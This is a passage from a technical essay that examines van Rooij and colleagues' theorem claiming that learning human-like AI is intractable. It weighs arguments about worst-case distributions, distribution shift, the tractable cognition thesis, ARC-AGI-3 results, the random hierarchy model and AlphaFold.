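Ingenia's goal might require her method to work on every distribution, even though her ignorance of the human distribution doesn't. She wants a machine with general intelligence, and people keep meeting situations that nobody has met before. A defender can argue that a general intelligence must succeed on every distribution, because a system suited to one fixed distribution would fail as soon as the world changed and so would lack what makes human intelligence general.

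Van Rooij and colleagues, who presented the theorem, make the claims about people themselves, but the step from those claims to the worst-case framing is a reconstruction. They describe a human-level system as one able to "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". A person can play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. They add that single capacities such as language and perception are also general, because each operates on an unbounded set of situations. Two of them, van Rooij and Guest (2026), repeat the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds. They write that human capacities "can handle unbounded situations across many domains".

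When the 2024 paper came out, van Rooij gave the press the everyday example of a conversation. People may recall something they said fifteen minutes or a year ago, or something another person explained to them half a lifetime ago, and any of it may turn out to matter. Guest added that machine learning could never match this, because the world would run out of natural resources first.

In the theorem's terms, the situation includes everything the speaker might recall, so n is enormous. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 290 million in forty years, or roughly 14 billion bits of text. But a long situation needn't be hard. Suppose the bits are random and the right reply depends on exactly one of them. The simple learner that found the 417th bit of a 1,000-bit string would now need about 80 samples and 28 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. If the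 reply could instead depend on the bits in any way that a short program can express, the learner would face the theorem's hard cases. Real conversation lies somewhere between these extremes, and the example doesn't show where.

### From "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically"

Van Rooij and Guest changed the main claim of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* after the preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In the journal version, they wrote that AI systems "cannot realistically approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable domain-general way".

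Two other sentences are weaker in the article than in the preprint. The preprint says that machine learning will not deliver tractable accounts of general capacities such as reasoning and planning, while the article says there is "no good reason to believe" that it will. The preprint also says that anyone who calls an AI system a theory of cognition is overstating its scope, while the article says that they are more likely than not overstating it.

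"Realistically" better describes what an intractability theorem can show, since an intractable task is still possible in principle, so this change is more a correction than a concession. Adding "domain-general" concedes more, since it leaves room for systems that reliably approximate people within particular domains. The preprint already acknowledged in a footnote that AI systems "may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks", and the article moves this limit into the main claim.

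Other statements are as strong as before. Both versions say that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. Radboud University announced the article in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), where van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, and that technology companies won't even get close.

The concession creates a problem for the theorem because AI-by-Learning sets a low standard. Suppose again that guessing succeeds in 25 percent of situations. A narrow system recognises the 1 percent of situations that belong to well-circumscribed tasks, responds like a human in 90 percent of those, and guesses everywhere else. Its overall score is 25.65 percent. The pass mark in the earlier example with 1,000-bit situations was 25.0001 percent, so the system passes easily. It would still pass with larger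 situations as long as the share of such tasks didn't shrink too fast.

If the theorem applied to the human distribution, it would rule out even this narrow success. Van Rooij and Guest can therefore accept that efficient learners reliably mimic people on some tasks only if those tasks are a negligible part of human life or the theorem doesn't cover the human distribution. The example also shows that AI-by-Learning doesn't test for generality, because it measures average success over situations drawn from D, and a system can raise its average even if it can do only one thing.

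### The theorem contains no distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it is used on. Suppose a learner watches the staff of an office, who call colleagues by their first names and visitors by their surnames. During training, every colleague wears a badge and no visitor does, so the rules "first names for colleagues" and "first names for people with badges" both fit the data perfectly. If the firm then starts giving visitors badges, the staff will still call them by their surnames, but a learner that has settled on the badge rule will call them by their first names.

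Neither more data from the training period nor a faster computer would have helped, because the two rules agree on every example from that period. The learner needed an inductive bias towards the right rule, or some background knowledge about what badges are for. Intractability is a different problem, in which the data are enough to identify a good program but finding it takes too long.

AI-by-Learning has no counterpart to the change in the office. Ingenia's training samples and the test situations in the success condition all come from D. The reduction in the proof also checks each learned program on "additional samples" from D. If D covers only the period before visitors got badges, the badge rule scores 100 percent. If D covers both periods, Ingenia sees visitors with badges during training about as often as her system will meet them later. If they make up 1 percent of all situations,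 the chance that 1,000 samples include none is less than one in 20,000.

The theorem does cover novelty in a weaker sense. When situations are random strings of 1,000 bits, Ingenia's system will almost never see one that was in its training data. It therefore has to generalise to new situations, though these come from the same source, and in the same proportions, as the ones it learned from.

A defender might answer that D includes all possible situations, including future ones, so the human distribution already covers novelty. That reading fits the paper's description of D, but it also lets Ingenia sample from the future. This would give her one more advantage over real engineers, who must train their systems on the past. Distribution shift is an obstacle for those engineers, possibly a severe one, but the Ingenia theorem does not measure it.

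Novelty can therefore support the worst-case framing only indirectly, as a reason to require a method that works "regardless of the distribution", a phrase Guerzhoy quotes from the appendix.

### Many situations, one distribution

That reason depends on treating a wide range of situations as if it were a wide range of distributions. A pocket calculator can add pairs of numbers that nobody has added before, and if its display had no limit, there would always be new sums for it to do. But it always follows the same rule. Being able to learn every other way of assigning an answer to a pair of numbers wouldn't make it a more general adding machine.

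The chess player who works out why an opponent left, and later writes a novel, similarly shows that one mind can respond to very different situations. All three activities can belong to a single distribution, which pairs each situation with the behaviours people might show in it. The claim that people can deal with every situation is about the range of s, but the theorem's requirement is about the range of D, which includes distributions that pair the same situations with entirely different behaviours.

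A better version of the defender's argument is that people learn new languages, games and trades, as well as applying what they already know to new cases. Each presents a new distribution of situations and correct responses. A child who grows up in Japan learns different behaviour from one who grows up in Brazil, although either could have learned the other's. A human-like system would therefore have to be able to learn, and to master many distributions. But van Rooij's earlier work suggests that "many" doesn't have to mean every sampleable distribution.

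### The tractable cognition thesis

Psychologists often describe a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, such as from a scene to a list of the objects in it. Many functions that look plausible would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. The tractable cognition thesis holds that human capacities cannot be functions of this kind. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* argues that because people have limited resources for thinking, they can only have capacities that those resources let them exercise in a realistic time.

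Van Rooij defended the thesis in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), and the 2024 paper is compatible with it. If it is true, the human ability to learn is tractable as well. But according to the Ingenia theorem, every efficient learner fails on some sampleable distribution. People must therefore fail on some sampleable distributions, and a system can be human-like without mastering them all. (Strictly speaking, the theorem covers only learners that can keep their programs within any size limit, and brains may not be able to do this. Standard assumptions in cryptography lead to the same conclusion without the limit.)

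It's easy to find distributions that people can't learn. The earlier puzzle of the secret positions is like a panel of 1,000 switches with a lamp that lights whenever an odd number of the switches in a secret set are up. A computer can find the set in seconds, but a person who only watched the panel would learn nothing, even over a lifetime. Nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. A system that could learn the set by watching would be less human-like than one that couldn't.

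This argument takes "tractable" to mean "solvable in polynomial time", which van Rooij considers too strict. She warns that this definition could lead psychologists to reject true theories, and she proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than polynomially only with a particular feature of the input, called the parameter. For example, a method might take 2ᵏ × n steps, where k is the number of people whose beliefs a reasoner has to track and n is the length of the story about them. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, it needs about a million steps. People could rely on such a method as long as k stayed small, even though it would be impractical for large k.

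The defense fails even under the wider definition. If people could master every sampleable distribution while the parameter stayed below a fixed bound, they would learn in polynomial time, and by the theorem no such learner exists. If the parameter had to grow without limit, people couldn't learn some distributions in a lifetime.

Under this definition, if candidate programs run in polynomial time, as the paper allows, Ingenia can try every program of length K or less in time of about 2ᴷ multiplied by a polynomial in n. AI-by-Learning is therefore fixed-parameter tractable when K is the parameter. This doesn't help her in practice, because a program for human behaviour is presumably long. But by the standard van Rooij prefers for psychology, whether AI-by-Learning is intractable depends on how long that program has to be, which nobody knows.

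Her work also contains a method for dealing with intractable models. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) say that an intractability result need not refute a theory of a capacity, but is a sign that the theory is "underconstrained". In their example, a theory of how an animal chooses foraging sites is intractable in general, but becomes tractable if the animal considers at most five sites or if every site has enough food. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues apply the same idea to models that are intractable when their inputs are unrestricted, and look for restrictions that make them tractable.

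The AI-by-Learning model places almost no restrictions on its inputs. If Ingenia's task were a psychological capacity, a researcher following this method would ask which distributions make the task hard and whether real cases have to include them. The 2024 paper instead concludes that the task itself is infeasible.

A defender can point out that psychologists know people forage, reason and talk, so they can be sure that a tractable version of the right theory exists. But nobody knows whether engineers can create human-like AI, so an intractable model of their task might be accurate. This difference is a fair reason not to assume that a suitable restriction exists, but it isn't evidence that none does.

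### Does the limit apply only to the engineer?

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that human cognition is tractable. Their model lets every candidate program A run in polynomial time, so the theorem holds "even if human cognitive computations are all tractable". The theorem limits Ingenia's search for a program, not what people or the program can do.

This is correct as a defence of the theorem's consistency. Human cognition can be tractable even if the search for a program that reproduces it is intractable, just as a combination lock is easy to open with the right numbers even if those numbers are hard to find.

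This defence undermines the appeal to novelty it is meant to support. The appeal rests on the finished system's need to cope with new languages, new games and a changing world. That is a requirement on A, whereas the worst-case framing places its requirement on 𝕄, the method that produces A. The generality of A is therefore no reason to require that 𝕄 work on every distribution, just as a locksmith copying a master key has to copy only one key, even if it opens every door in the building.

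The same is true if A has to be a learner. Ingenia can define a situation as the current position in an unfamiliar game plus everything the person has seen of that game so far, and the behaviour as the person's next move. Her samples then show people at every stage of learning many different games. A program that imitated this behaviour would itself learn new games, but Ingenia would still have extracted it from one distribution.

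The tractable cognition thesis also bears on the class of distributions that novelty seems to require. If human learning is efficient, then one efficient learner, the human one, succeeds on all the distributions that a person could learn to deal with, such as every human language, every playable game and every trade. This class is therefore not hard in the worst-case sense. A defender of worst-case framing can make it hard by adding distributions that people can't learn, but a human-like system doesn't need those.

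The remaining point in the rejoinder is that Ingenia doesn't have the human learner and must find it, or something like it, which could be extremely difficult. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), which van Rooij co-wrote, calls it a key challenge for cognitive scientists to explain how cognition can both fit a complex world and be tractable. According to van Rooij and Guest, existing models of cognition are either tractable and restricted to narrow domains, or general and intractable. If psychologists who have studied people for decades can't describe a learner that is both general and efficient, engineers shouldn't expect to find one easily. This is a reason to think the search is hard for people with present knowledge, but it gives no lower bound on the computation the search requires, and it doesn't depend on the worst-case framing.

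### What learning theory proves about change

Change might still make Ingenia's task harder than the theorem suggests, depending on the kind of change. It can't make the task easier in the worst case, because a distribution that never changes is a special case of one that may. If no efficient learner can handle every fixed distribution, none can handle every fixed or changing one.

A small shift in the distribution of situation-behaviour pairs can lower a program's accuracy only slightly. Suppose that no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points. A program that gave the right behaviour 90 percent of the time will still do so at least 85 percent of the time, because "the program is right" is itself an event. This holds for any program and any pair of distributions, but it doesn't help when the shift is large, as it would be if half of the people with badges were suddenly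 visitors.

Steve Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning Is Possible* (2021) covers much larger changes. Most of learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hanneke dropped this assumption and let situations come from any random process, so later ones can depend on earlier ones and differ from them completely. He kept only the function that gives the right answer for each situation fixed. A learner succeeds if its average error goes to zero over time, whatever that function is.

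Some processes make this impossible. If every second situation belongs to an entirely new kind, and experience with the old kinds carries no information about it, the learner has to guess half of the time forever. But if new kinds appear only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, there are 100 in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. Their share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and continues towards zero.

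Hanneke proved that a condition of this sort is necessary when the learner is told the right answer after each prediction. The number of kinds of situation that have appeared must shrink toward zero as a fraction of the number of rounds, no matter how the situations are divided into separate kinds. Moïse Blanchard showed in 2022 that the condition is also sufficient, and that a single learner succeeds on every process that meets it.

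Another of Hanneke's settings is closer to an AI system in use. The learner stops receiving answers after training but continues to see new situations and can adjust to them. He found the exact condition for success here too. It requires, roughly, that ever rarer sets of situations make up an ever smaller share of what the learner sees in the long run. A single learner again succeeds whenever success is possible, but no single learner can do this if it must stay frozen after training. Continuing to adapt therefore helps even without feedback.

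These theorems contradict the idea that learning needs a stable source of data, but they are consistent with the Ingenia theorem because they put no limit on computing time or on how long the error takes to fall. If each situation is described by n bits, a learner could in principle wait until it had seen all 2ⁿ of them. Hanneke's function also stays fixed, whereas human customs change.

Learning a changing rule doesn't necessarily require impossible amounts of data, though. Suppose a program of L bits generates all of someone's behaviour over time, including every change. A predictor with unlimited computing power could assign equal probability to all 2ᴸ programs of that length and update the probabilities after every observation. Its total expected surprise would exceed that of a predictor using the true program by at most L bits over any number of rounds. If L is a million, the average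 excess over 100 million rounds is at most 0.01 bits per round. Changes in behaviour pose no special problem for this predictor because the true program already includes them. Its weakness is that it has to keep track of 2ᴸ programs.

The remaining obstacle is therefore computing time, which Hirahara and Nanashima address in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). They study adaptively changing distributions, which Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum introduced in a 2006 paper on learning to impersonate someone. In this model, a process begins with a secret. In every round it produces an output and updates its internal state, so its behaviour can change with what has happened so far. An observer watches for a while and then has to predict how the process will behave next, as an impostor would have to do to take someone's place in a conversation.

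Hirahara and Nanashima proved that an efficient learner can do this on average, without knowing how the process works, if one-way functions don't exist. Modern encryption relies on these hard-to-invert functions, and most theorists believe that they exist, so the result's assumption is probably false. The result also holds only on average, which means that the learner does well on most of the processes that some efficient procedure generates but may fail on a few.

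Another result in their paper bears more directly on the defender's argument. They show that several average-case learning tasks are equivalent, so if one is feasible, all are. These tasks include learning adaptively changing distributions and agnostic learning, in which the distribution is fixed and the learner must do nearly as well as the best available rule. In this setting, change adds no hardness of its own. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict certain changing processes, but the same is true of certain fixed distributions.

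This weakens the claim that efficient learners must fail in a changing world even if they can succeed in a stable one, though it doesn't settle whether human behaviour is one of the hard processes. Learners fail when new situations have nothing in common with old ones, or when the rule changes without any pattern, but people can't cope with those changes either. If an office tossed a coin every morning to decide whether "yes" would mean yes or no that day, and told nobody the result, experienced staff would misunderstand "yes" as often as newcomers.

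### Evidence from unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, directly tests how AI systems handle novelty. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a solution. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that wins by long trial and error scores poorly.

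The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve all the environments. The paper's April revision gives a score of 0.50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best AI model at the benchmark's release. The foundation published a score of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and a score of 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

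The last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day on a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare the model with others. The difference suggests that memory management was responsible for much of the remaining shortfall, but it doesn't measure how well the model learned during training.

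In March, a defender could have cited these scores as a sign that learned systems can't deal with new situations. Six months later, that claim is hard to maintain, at least for situations of this kind. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the performance of such systems "cannot scale up", but it rose by more than 60 percentage points on a test designed around unfamiliar problems.

However, the results don't refute the theorem. According to the theorem, every efficient learner fails on some sampleable distribution, which is compatible with a high score on one collection of games. The low March score didn't support the theorem, because poor results for particular models on particular games don't show that every efficient learner would fail on them. The developers also weren't restricted to Ingenia's materials. They trained their models partly by trial and error on tasks with checkable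 answers, which gives a model information that samples of human behaviour may not contain.

The benchmark doesn't measure human-likeness either. A system can win a game in a way that no person would, whereas AI-by-Learning concerns whether its behaviour is among those that humans might show. It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games are to a model. The foundation keeps some environments private, but once a benchmark is released, developers can train on similar games. Part of the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent may reflect practice with this style of puzzle, but how much can't be determined from the scores alone.

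How the foundation chose its games is more informative for this debate than any of the scores. It tested the games on people and designed them around basic notions, such as objects and their movement, that people bring to any new problem. A game that followed an arbitrary program, like the panel with 1,000 switches, could not have qualified, because the human testers would have failed it. So to measure how well a system copes with novelty, researchers chose from the problems that people can solve, not from all sampleable distributions.

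A test closer to the theorem would use increasingly large versions of one family of games and measure how much training a system needs at each size. If the training needed rose exponentially for every method anyone tried, while people continued to learn the larger games without much trouble, the defender would have some empirical support for a claim about human-like learning. ARC-AGI-3 wasn't built for this, and its scores don't show how the training needed grows with n.

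## Third reply: critics have not specified the structure a learner could use

Guerzhoy says that human behaviour is highly structured, but neither he nor anyone else has described that structure precisely enough to prove that a learner could exploit it. A defender of the theorem can reply that critics rely on something they can't define.

This reply starts from a public challenge that Iris van Rooij, a co-author of the paper, made in August 2023, when it was still a preprint. She challenged doubters to present an algorithm that provably and tractably solves AI-by-Learning. In a post that month, which Guerzhoy cites, she implied that the requirement that D be sampleable matters. She and her co-authors don't appear to have published a response to Guerzhoy's 2026 article, so the fuller argument below is a reconstruction.

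### Structure doesn't guarantee easy learning

The claim that human behaviour is structured is too vague to be a mathematical premise, so nothing about learning follows from it. Guerzhoy's own example of helpful structure shows how exact such a premise has to be. Satisfiability is easy when each condition mentions at most two variables, which anyone can check, but NP-hard when conditions may mention three. Someone who knew only that the conditions were "fairly short" could not tell whether the problem was easy or NP-hard.

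Structure can also be precise and simple without making learning easy. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a limited number of internal states. A turnstile, for example, is an automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that no efficient learner can predict the behaviour of every automaton from examples, if certain problems behind modern encryption, such as factoring large numbers, are as hard as they seem. So a critic who discovered that people are automata would know a lot about human structure, but might be no closer to an efficient learner.

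Even a complete description of a distribution may not be enough for a learner to imitate it. Physicists use Ising models to describe magnets as grids of tiny arrows that influence one another. For some of these models, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can learn to produce new samples, even if it gets plenty of examples and the exact strength of every influence. These particular models can't describe human behaviour if human behaviour can be sampled efficiently, because no program can sample from them efficiently.

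The defender is therefore right that calling a distribution "structured" isn't enough to prove it learnable, but Guerzhoy doesn't use the word for that purpose. He mentions chess and natural images only to show that the human distribution differs from an arbitrary one, and his main objection doesn't depend on these examples.

### What the challenge asks for

AI-by-Learning, as the proof uses it, requires a method that works on every sampleable distribution. Van Rooij's challenge to critics, taken literally, is to produce such a method. According to the theorem, no efficient one exists, and Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work when the distribution D is arbitrary. Both sides therefore expect nobody to meet the challenge, so critics' failure to meet it favours neither side.

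Suppose someone argues that no doctor can cure every disease, so no doctor can cure your ear infection. You object that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Asking you to name a doctor who can cure every disease wouldn't answer your objection.

The sampleability restriction doesn't change this, since it still lets in distributions that have nothing to do with people.

A more useful challenge would ask critics to describe a class of distributions that includes the human one, and to present an efficient learner that provably succeeds on the whole class. That is a reasonable thing to ask of anyone who claims to know that machines can learn human-like behaviour. It would require four things:

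- a mathematical definition of the class, with distributions for situations of every size n
- a learning algorithm
- a proof that the algorithm succeeds on the class in polynomial time
- evidence that human behaviour belongs to the class, or comes close enough for the proof to be useful

The first three are mathematical, while the last is an empirical question about people. The class also can't contain only the human distribution, because a learner that simply prints the right program would then meet the challenge.

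### Who has to prove what

The challenge treats doubt about the theorem as a claim that AI-by-Learning is solvable. But the dispute involves three claims that each need different evidence: that the proof doesn't establish its main conclusion, that machines can efficiently learn human-like behaviour, and that they can't.

To show that the proof fails, a critic only needs to find a step that doesn't follow. For example, in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Percy Heawood found a mistake in the proof in 1890. He was right about the mistake, although he didn't produce a map that needed five colours. He couldn't have, because the theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. Heawood also used Kempe's method to prove the weaker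 result that five colours always suffice.

The Ingenia theorem's headline claim might likewise be true, and somebody might one day prove it by another route, but that wouldn't justify this proof's step from arbitrary distributions to the human one. For now, the proof supports a weaker result, as Kempe's did.

Anyone who claims that machines can efficiently learn human-like behaviour has much more to prove, so the defender can fairly ask them to specify the structure a learner could use. That includes the people van Rooij and colleagues had in mind, who say that such machines are inevitable, but not Guerzhoy, who makes no such claim.

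A working machine would be evidence for learnability even without a proof. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will probably come before any formal proof that the system is truly human-level or that such a system is possible. A defender could object that a demonstration on today's situations wouldn't show how the resources needed for learning grow with n, so it wouldn't establish tractability in the technical sense. But most people who want to know whether machines can learn to behave like humans would be satisfied with a machine that had done it.

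Van Rooij and colleagues claim that machines can't learn human-like behaviour, and say they have formally proved that creating such systems is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They therefore face the same demand for a definition as their critics, since nobody can prove a reduction to the problem of learning human behaviour without one. Guerzhoy allows that somebody might be able to check such a reduction empirically instead.

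The missing definition must cover both D, the probabilities with which people meet situations and respond to them, and B_s, the set of behaviours that humans might display in a situation. If a colleague asks "How was your weekend?", then "Quiet, thanks" is in the set. It is less clear whether bursting into tears or answering in Latin belongs there, since someone might do either. If B_s contains everything anyone could conceivably do, almost any response counts as human-like. If it contains only common responses, someone has to specify how common. These questions can stay open in a theorem about every distribution, because the labels are constructed in the proof, but a theorem about people requires answers to them.

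Guerzhoy admits that his own side has trouble here too, calling human-level language generation "inherently difficult to formalize". He considers the Turing test as one candidate, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. A stricter version would let experts question the machine in any context and check its knowledge and reasoning. He expects some sceptics to reject even this. The stricter test also wouldn't be enough for the theorem, because a test of success doesn't define the data Ingenia has to learn from.

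He also separates the claim that a limit exists, which needs a proof, from the claim that it may exist, which is a conjecture or an intuition. If van Rooij and colleagues said that learning human-like behaviour may be intractable, they would not have to define the human distribution or give a reduction to it, and their theorem could be one reason to take the conjecture seriously.

### A specification of hierarchical data

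Guerzhoy mentions that any model of natural images has to account for their hierarchical structure. Edges make up shapes, shapes make up objects, and objects make up scenes. Similarly, in language, letters make up words and words make up phrases. The word "hierarchical" is as vague as "structured" on its own, but physicists have defined it precisely enough to calculate with.

Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024). The model generates strings of symbols, each labelled with a class, and the learner has to work out the class from the string. In Ingenia's terms, the string is the situation and the class is the behaviour.

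The model has five settings: the number of classes, the number of symbols in the vocabulary (v), the number of levels (L), the number of symbols that replace each symbol at the next level (s), and the number of alternative replacements for each symbol (m). Suppose there are eight classes, with v = 8, L = 5, s = 2 and m = 4. To generate a string, the model picks a class at random and replaces it with one of its four pairs of symbols. It then replaces each symbol in that pair with one of that symbol's own four pairs, giving four symbols, and continues until there are 32. In general, the final string has d = sᴸ symbols.

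The model draws the replacement rules at random once for each level and then keeps them fixed. No pair can stand for two different symbols, so someone who knew the rules could work backwards from any string to its class. A learner who doesn't know the rules can't test every possibility one by one, because with these settings there are about 4 × 10⁴² ways to choose the rules for one level and over 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose them for all five.

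A learner can use the fact that the four pairs that stand for the same hidden symbol are synonyms. Suppose "ca" and "dd" are two of these pairs. The choice between synonyms doesn't depend on the class, so strings that begin with "ca" belong to each class exactly as often as strings that begin with "dd". A learner can count how often each pair goes with each class, group the pairs whose counts match, and replace every pair in a group with the same new symbol. This shortens the string from 32 symbols to 16. The learner can then repeat the procedure until only the class is left.

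The learner needs enough examples for real differences in the counts to stand out from chance. Each additional level puts one more random choice among m alternatives between the class and any given pair, which weakens the connection between the two. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that the number of examples needed is about

P\* ≈ n_c × mᴸ,

where n_c is the number of classes. In the example this is 8 × 4⁵ = 8,192. Since the string length is d = 2ᴸ, the same formula equals 8 × d². The table shows how this compares with the number of different strings that the model can generate.

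| Length of string (d) | Levels (L) | Examples needed, approximately | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 16 | 4 | 2,048 | 8.6 billion |
| 32 | 5 | 8,192 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 64 | 6 | 32,768 | 6.8 × 10³⁸ |

Each time the length doubles, the learner needs four times as many examples (polynomial growth), while the number of possible strings is roughly squared (exponential growth). In experiments, deep neural networks (those with many layers) learned the task from about the predicted number of examples. At about the same point, their internal responses stopped changing when researchers swapped synonyms. Networks with only one hidden layer needed exponentially many examples.

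This comes close to meeting the more useful version of van Rooij's challenge. There is a defined class of distributions, all of them sampleable, and a learner that succeeds on typical members without knowing in advance which one it faces. It falls short because Cagnetta and colleagues didn't prove a theorem about trained networks. They estimated when the signal in the counts becomes larger than the noise and confirmed the estimate by experiment. In 2018, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had proved, under some further assumptions, that an algorithm learns a related model of images layer by layer.

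The word "typical" is important. Suppose the vocabulary has only two symbols, 0 and 1, and each can be written as two different pairs. If 0 becomes 00 or 11, and 1 becomes 01 or 10, at every level, then the class is 1 exactly when the finished string contains an odd number of 1s. Every pair occurs equally often in both classes, so a learner gains nothing by counting pairs, however many examples it has. If instead the first symbol of each pair always equals the symbol that the pair replaces, the class is the first symbol of the string. Both cases fit the definition of the hierarchy. With larger vocabularies and random rules, cases like the first are very rare, but a critic who said only that human behaviour is hierarchical wouldn't have excluded them.

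The odd-number rule also shows that a specification must include the learner as well as the structure, because whether a structure can be exploited depends on the learner. Elimination, the method for solving simultaneous equations, finds such rules quickly when the data contain no errors. But engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its errors. An online essay, *The subset parity learning problem*, compares this kind of task to searching with a box that signals "warmer" or "colder" at the press of a button, where the signal depends on the searcher's progress only about once in 10³⁰ presses and is random the rest of the time.

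### How far the model is from people

The random hierarchy model leaves out most of what makes human behaviour difficult to predict. Every string in it has one correct class, but "I saw her duck" can be about a bird or a sudden movement. All strings have the same length, and all synonyms are equally common. Each string also contains everything the learner needs to classify it. When someone asks a friend "Are you coming tonight?", the reply may depend on an argument they had last week, and the friend could say many more than eight things.

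Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. In a 2024 follow-up, *Towards a Theory of How the Structure of Language Is Acquired by Deep Neural Networks*, Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart removed the class labels and had networks predict the next symbol from the earlier ones, which is how developers train language models. They worked out how much training data a network needs before it can use connections between distant symbols. From this they predicted how a network's error should depend on the amount of training text and on how much earlier text the network can see, and they confirmed the prediction on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. Real text therefore shares at least one statistical feature with the model. Many other distributions might share it, so this doesn't show that human writing belongs to the class, let alone human behaviour as a whole.

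Human behaviour will never fit a simple model exactly, so it also matters whether the learner tolerates errors. The learner in the hierarchy model does. Replacing a tenth of the labels with random ones would make every connection between pairs and classes a tenth weaker, and the learner would need about 23 percent more examples. But elimination fails when a tenth of the labels are wrong. A critic who hoped to apply such a specification to people would want a method like counting, whose guarantee still holds when the model is slightly wrong.

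The defender is right that nobody has a specification both rich enough to describe human behaviour and simple enough for a proof of this kind. The hierarchy model shows only that looking for one is coherent, and that a distribution can be unknown, have an enormous number of possible rules and still be learnable from a modest sample.

### AlphaFold and structure that nobody had specified

Learners can exploit structure that people have not yet described, which weakens this reply. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example.

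A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 300 has about 10³⁹⁰ possible sequences. Finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid and there are only two kinds of amino acid. Someone who knew only this might have concluded that no efficient program could predict how proteins fold.

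In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold took part in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the organisers publish the measured ones. John Jumper and colleagues reported the results in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold had learned from measured structures in a public database of about 170,000.

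The NP-hardness result is correct, but it concerns every possible chain in the simplified model, whereas AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins found in nature. Evolution tends to keep chains that fold reliably, since a protein that doesn't reach its working shape is often useless to the organism. Many of the hard cases may therefore not occur among natural proteins. DeepMind built a neural network that learned from natural proteins before anyone had turned this idea into a mathematical definition of "natural protein" and proved that a network could learn from such proteins.

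AlphaFold's designers knew a lot about proteins. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the sequences of related proteins contain clues about which parts are close together. AlphaFold receives these sequences as part of its input, and its network is designed for reasoning about distances in space. Its accuracy drops considerably when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. So the designers gave it a strong inductive bias, based on decades of biology, but they didn't have the kind of specification that van Rooij's challenge requires, with a defined class of distributions and a proof of success.

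AlphaFold is poor evidence that machines can learn to behave like people. The hardness result for proteins is about computing a shape, whereas the Ingenia theorem is about learning a program. The proteins AlphaFold predicts best also have one main shape, which scientists can measure, while people in the same situation behave differently and there is no agreed way to score a response as human-like. And since AlphaFold has been tested only on proteins of realistic length, its success doesn't prove that the resources needed for learning grow polynomially with n. AlphaFold does show, however, that critics' failure to specify a structure is poor evidence that machines can't learn human-like behaviour.

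### "Without additional assumptions on the class of models"

A 2024 workshop summary presents the Ingenia theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In one sense, this is a very general claim. People who prove theorems like to assume as little as possible, and a result that covers neural networks, logical circuits and methods nobody has invented yet seems stronger than one that covers neural networks alone.

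The phrase's effect on the headline depends on what "models" means. If the word means the programs a learner may produce, the theorem is indeed broad, apart from the size limit K.

If "models" means the possible sources of the data, the phrase describes a learner that can assume only that human behaviour is sampleable and that a short program can reproduce it. The theorem is then that learning is intractable for a learner that makes no other assumptions. Engineers make other assumptions whenever they choose a network design or a training method, and DeepMind's engineers made several about proteins. Engineers' assumptions about human behaviour may be wrong, but the theorem doesn't show that they are, or that learning would remain intractable if they were right.

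On this second reading, the qualifier conflicts with the word "intrinsically" in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract. An intrinsic difficulty would come from human cognition itself and remain whatever engineers assumed about it, but the difficulty in the qualified statement might disappear under a suitable assumption. With the qualifier included, the headline claim would be that no efficient method is guaranteed to learn human-like behaviour without further assumptions about that behaviour. Guerzhoy could accept this without changing his argument.

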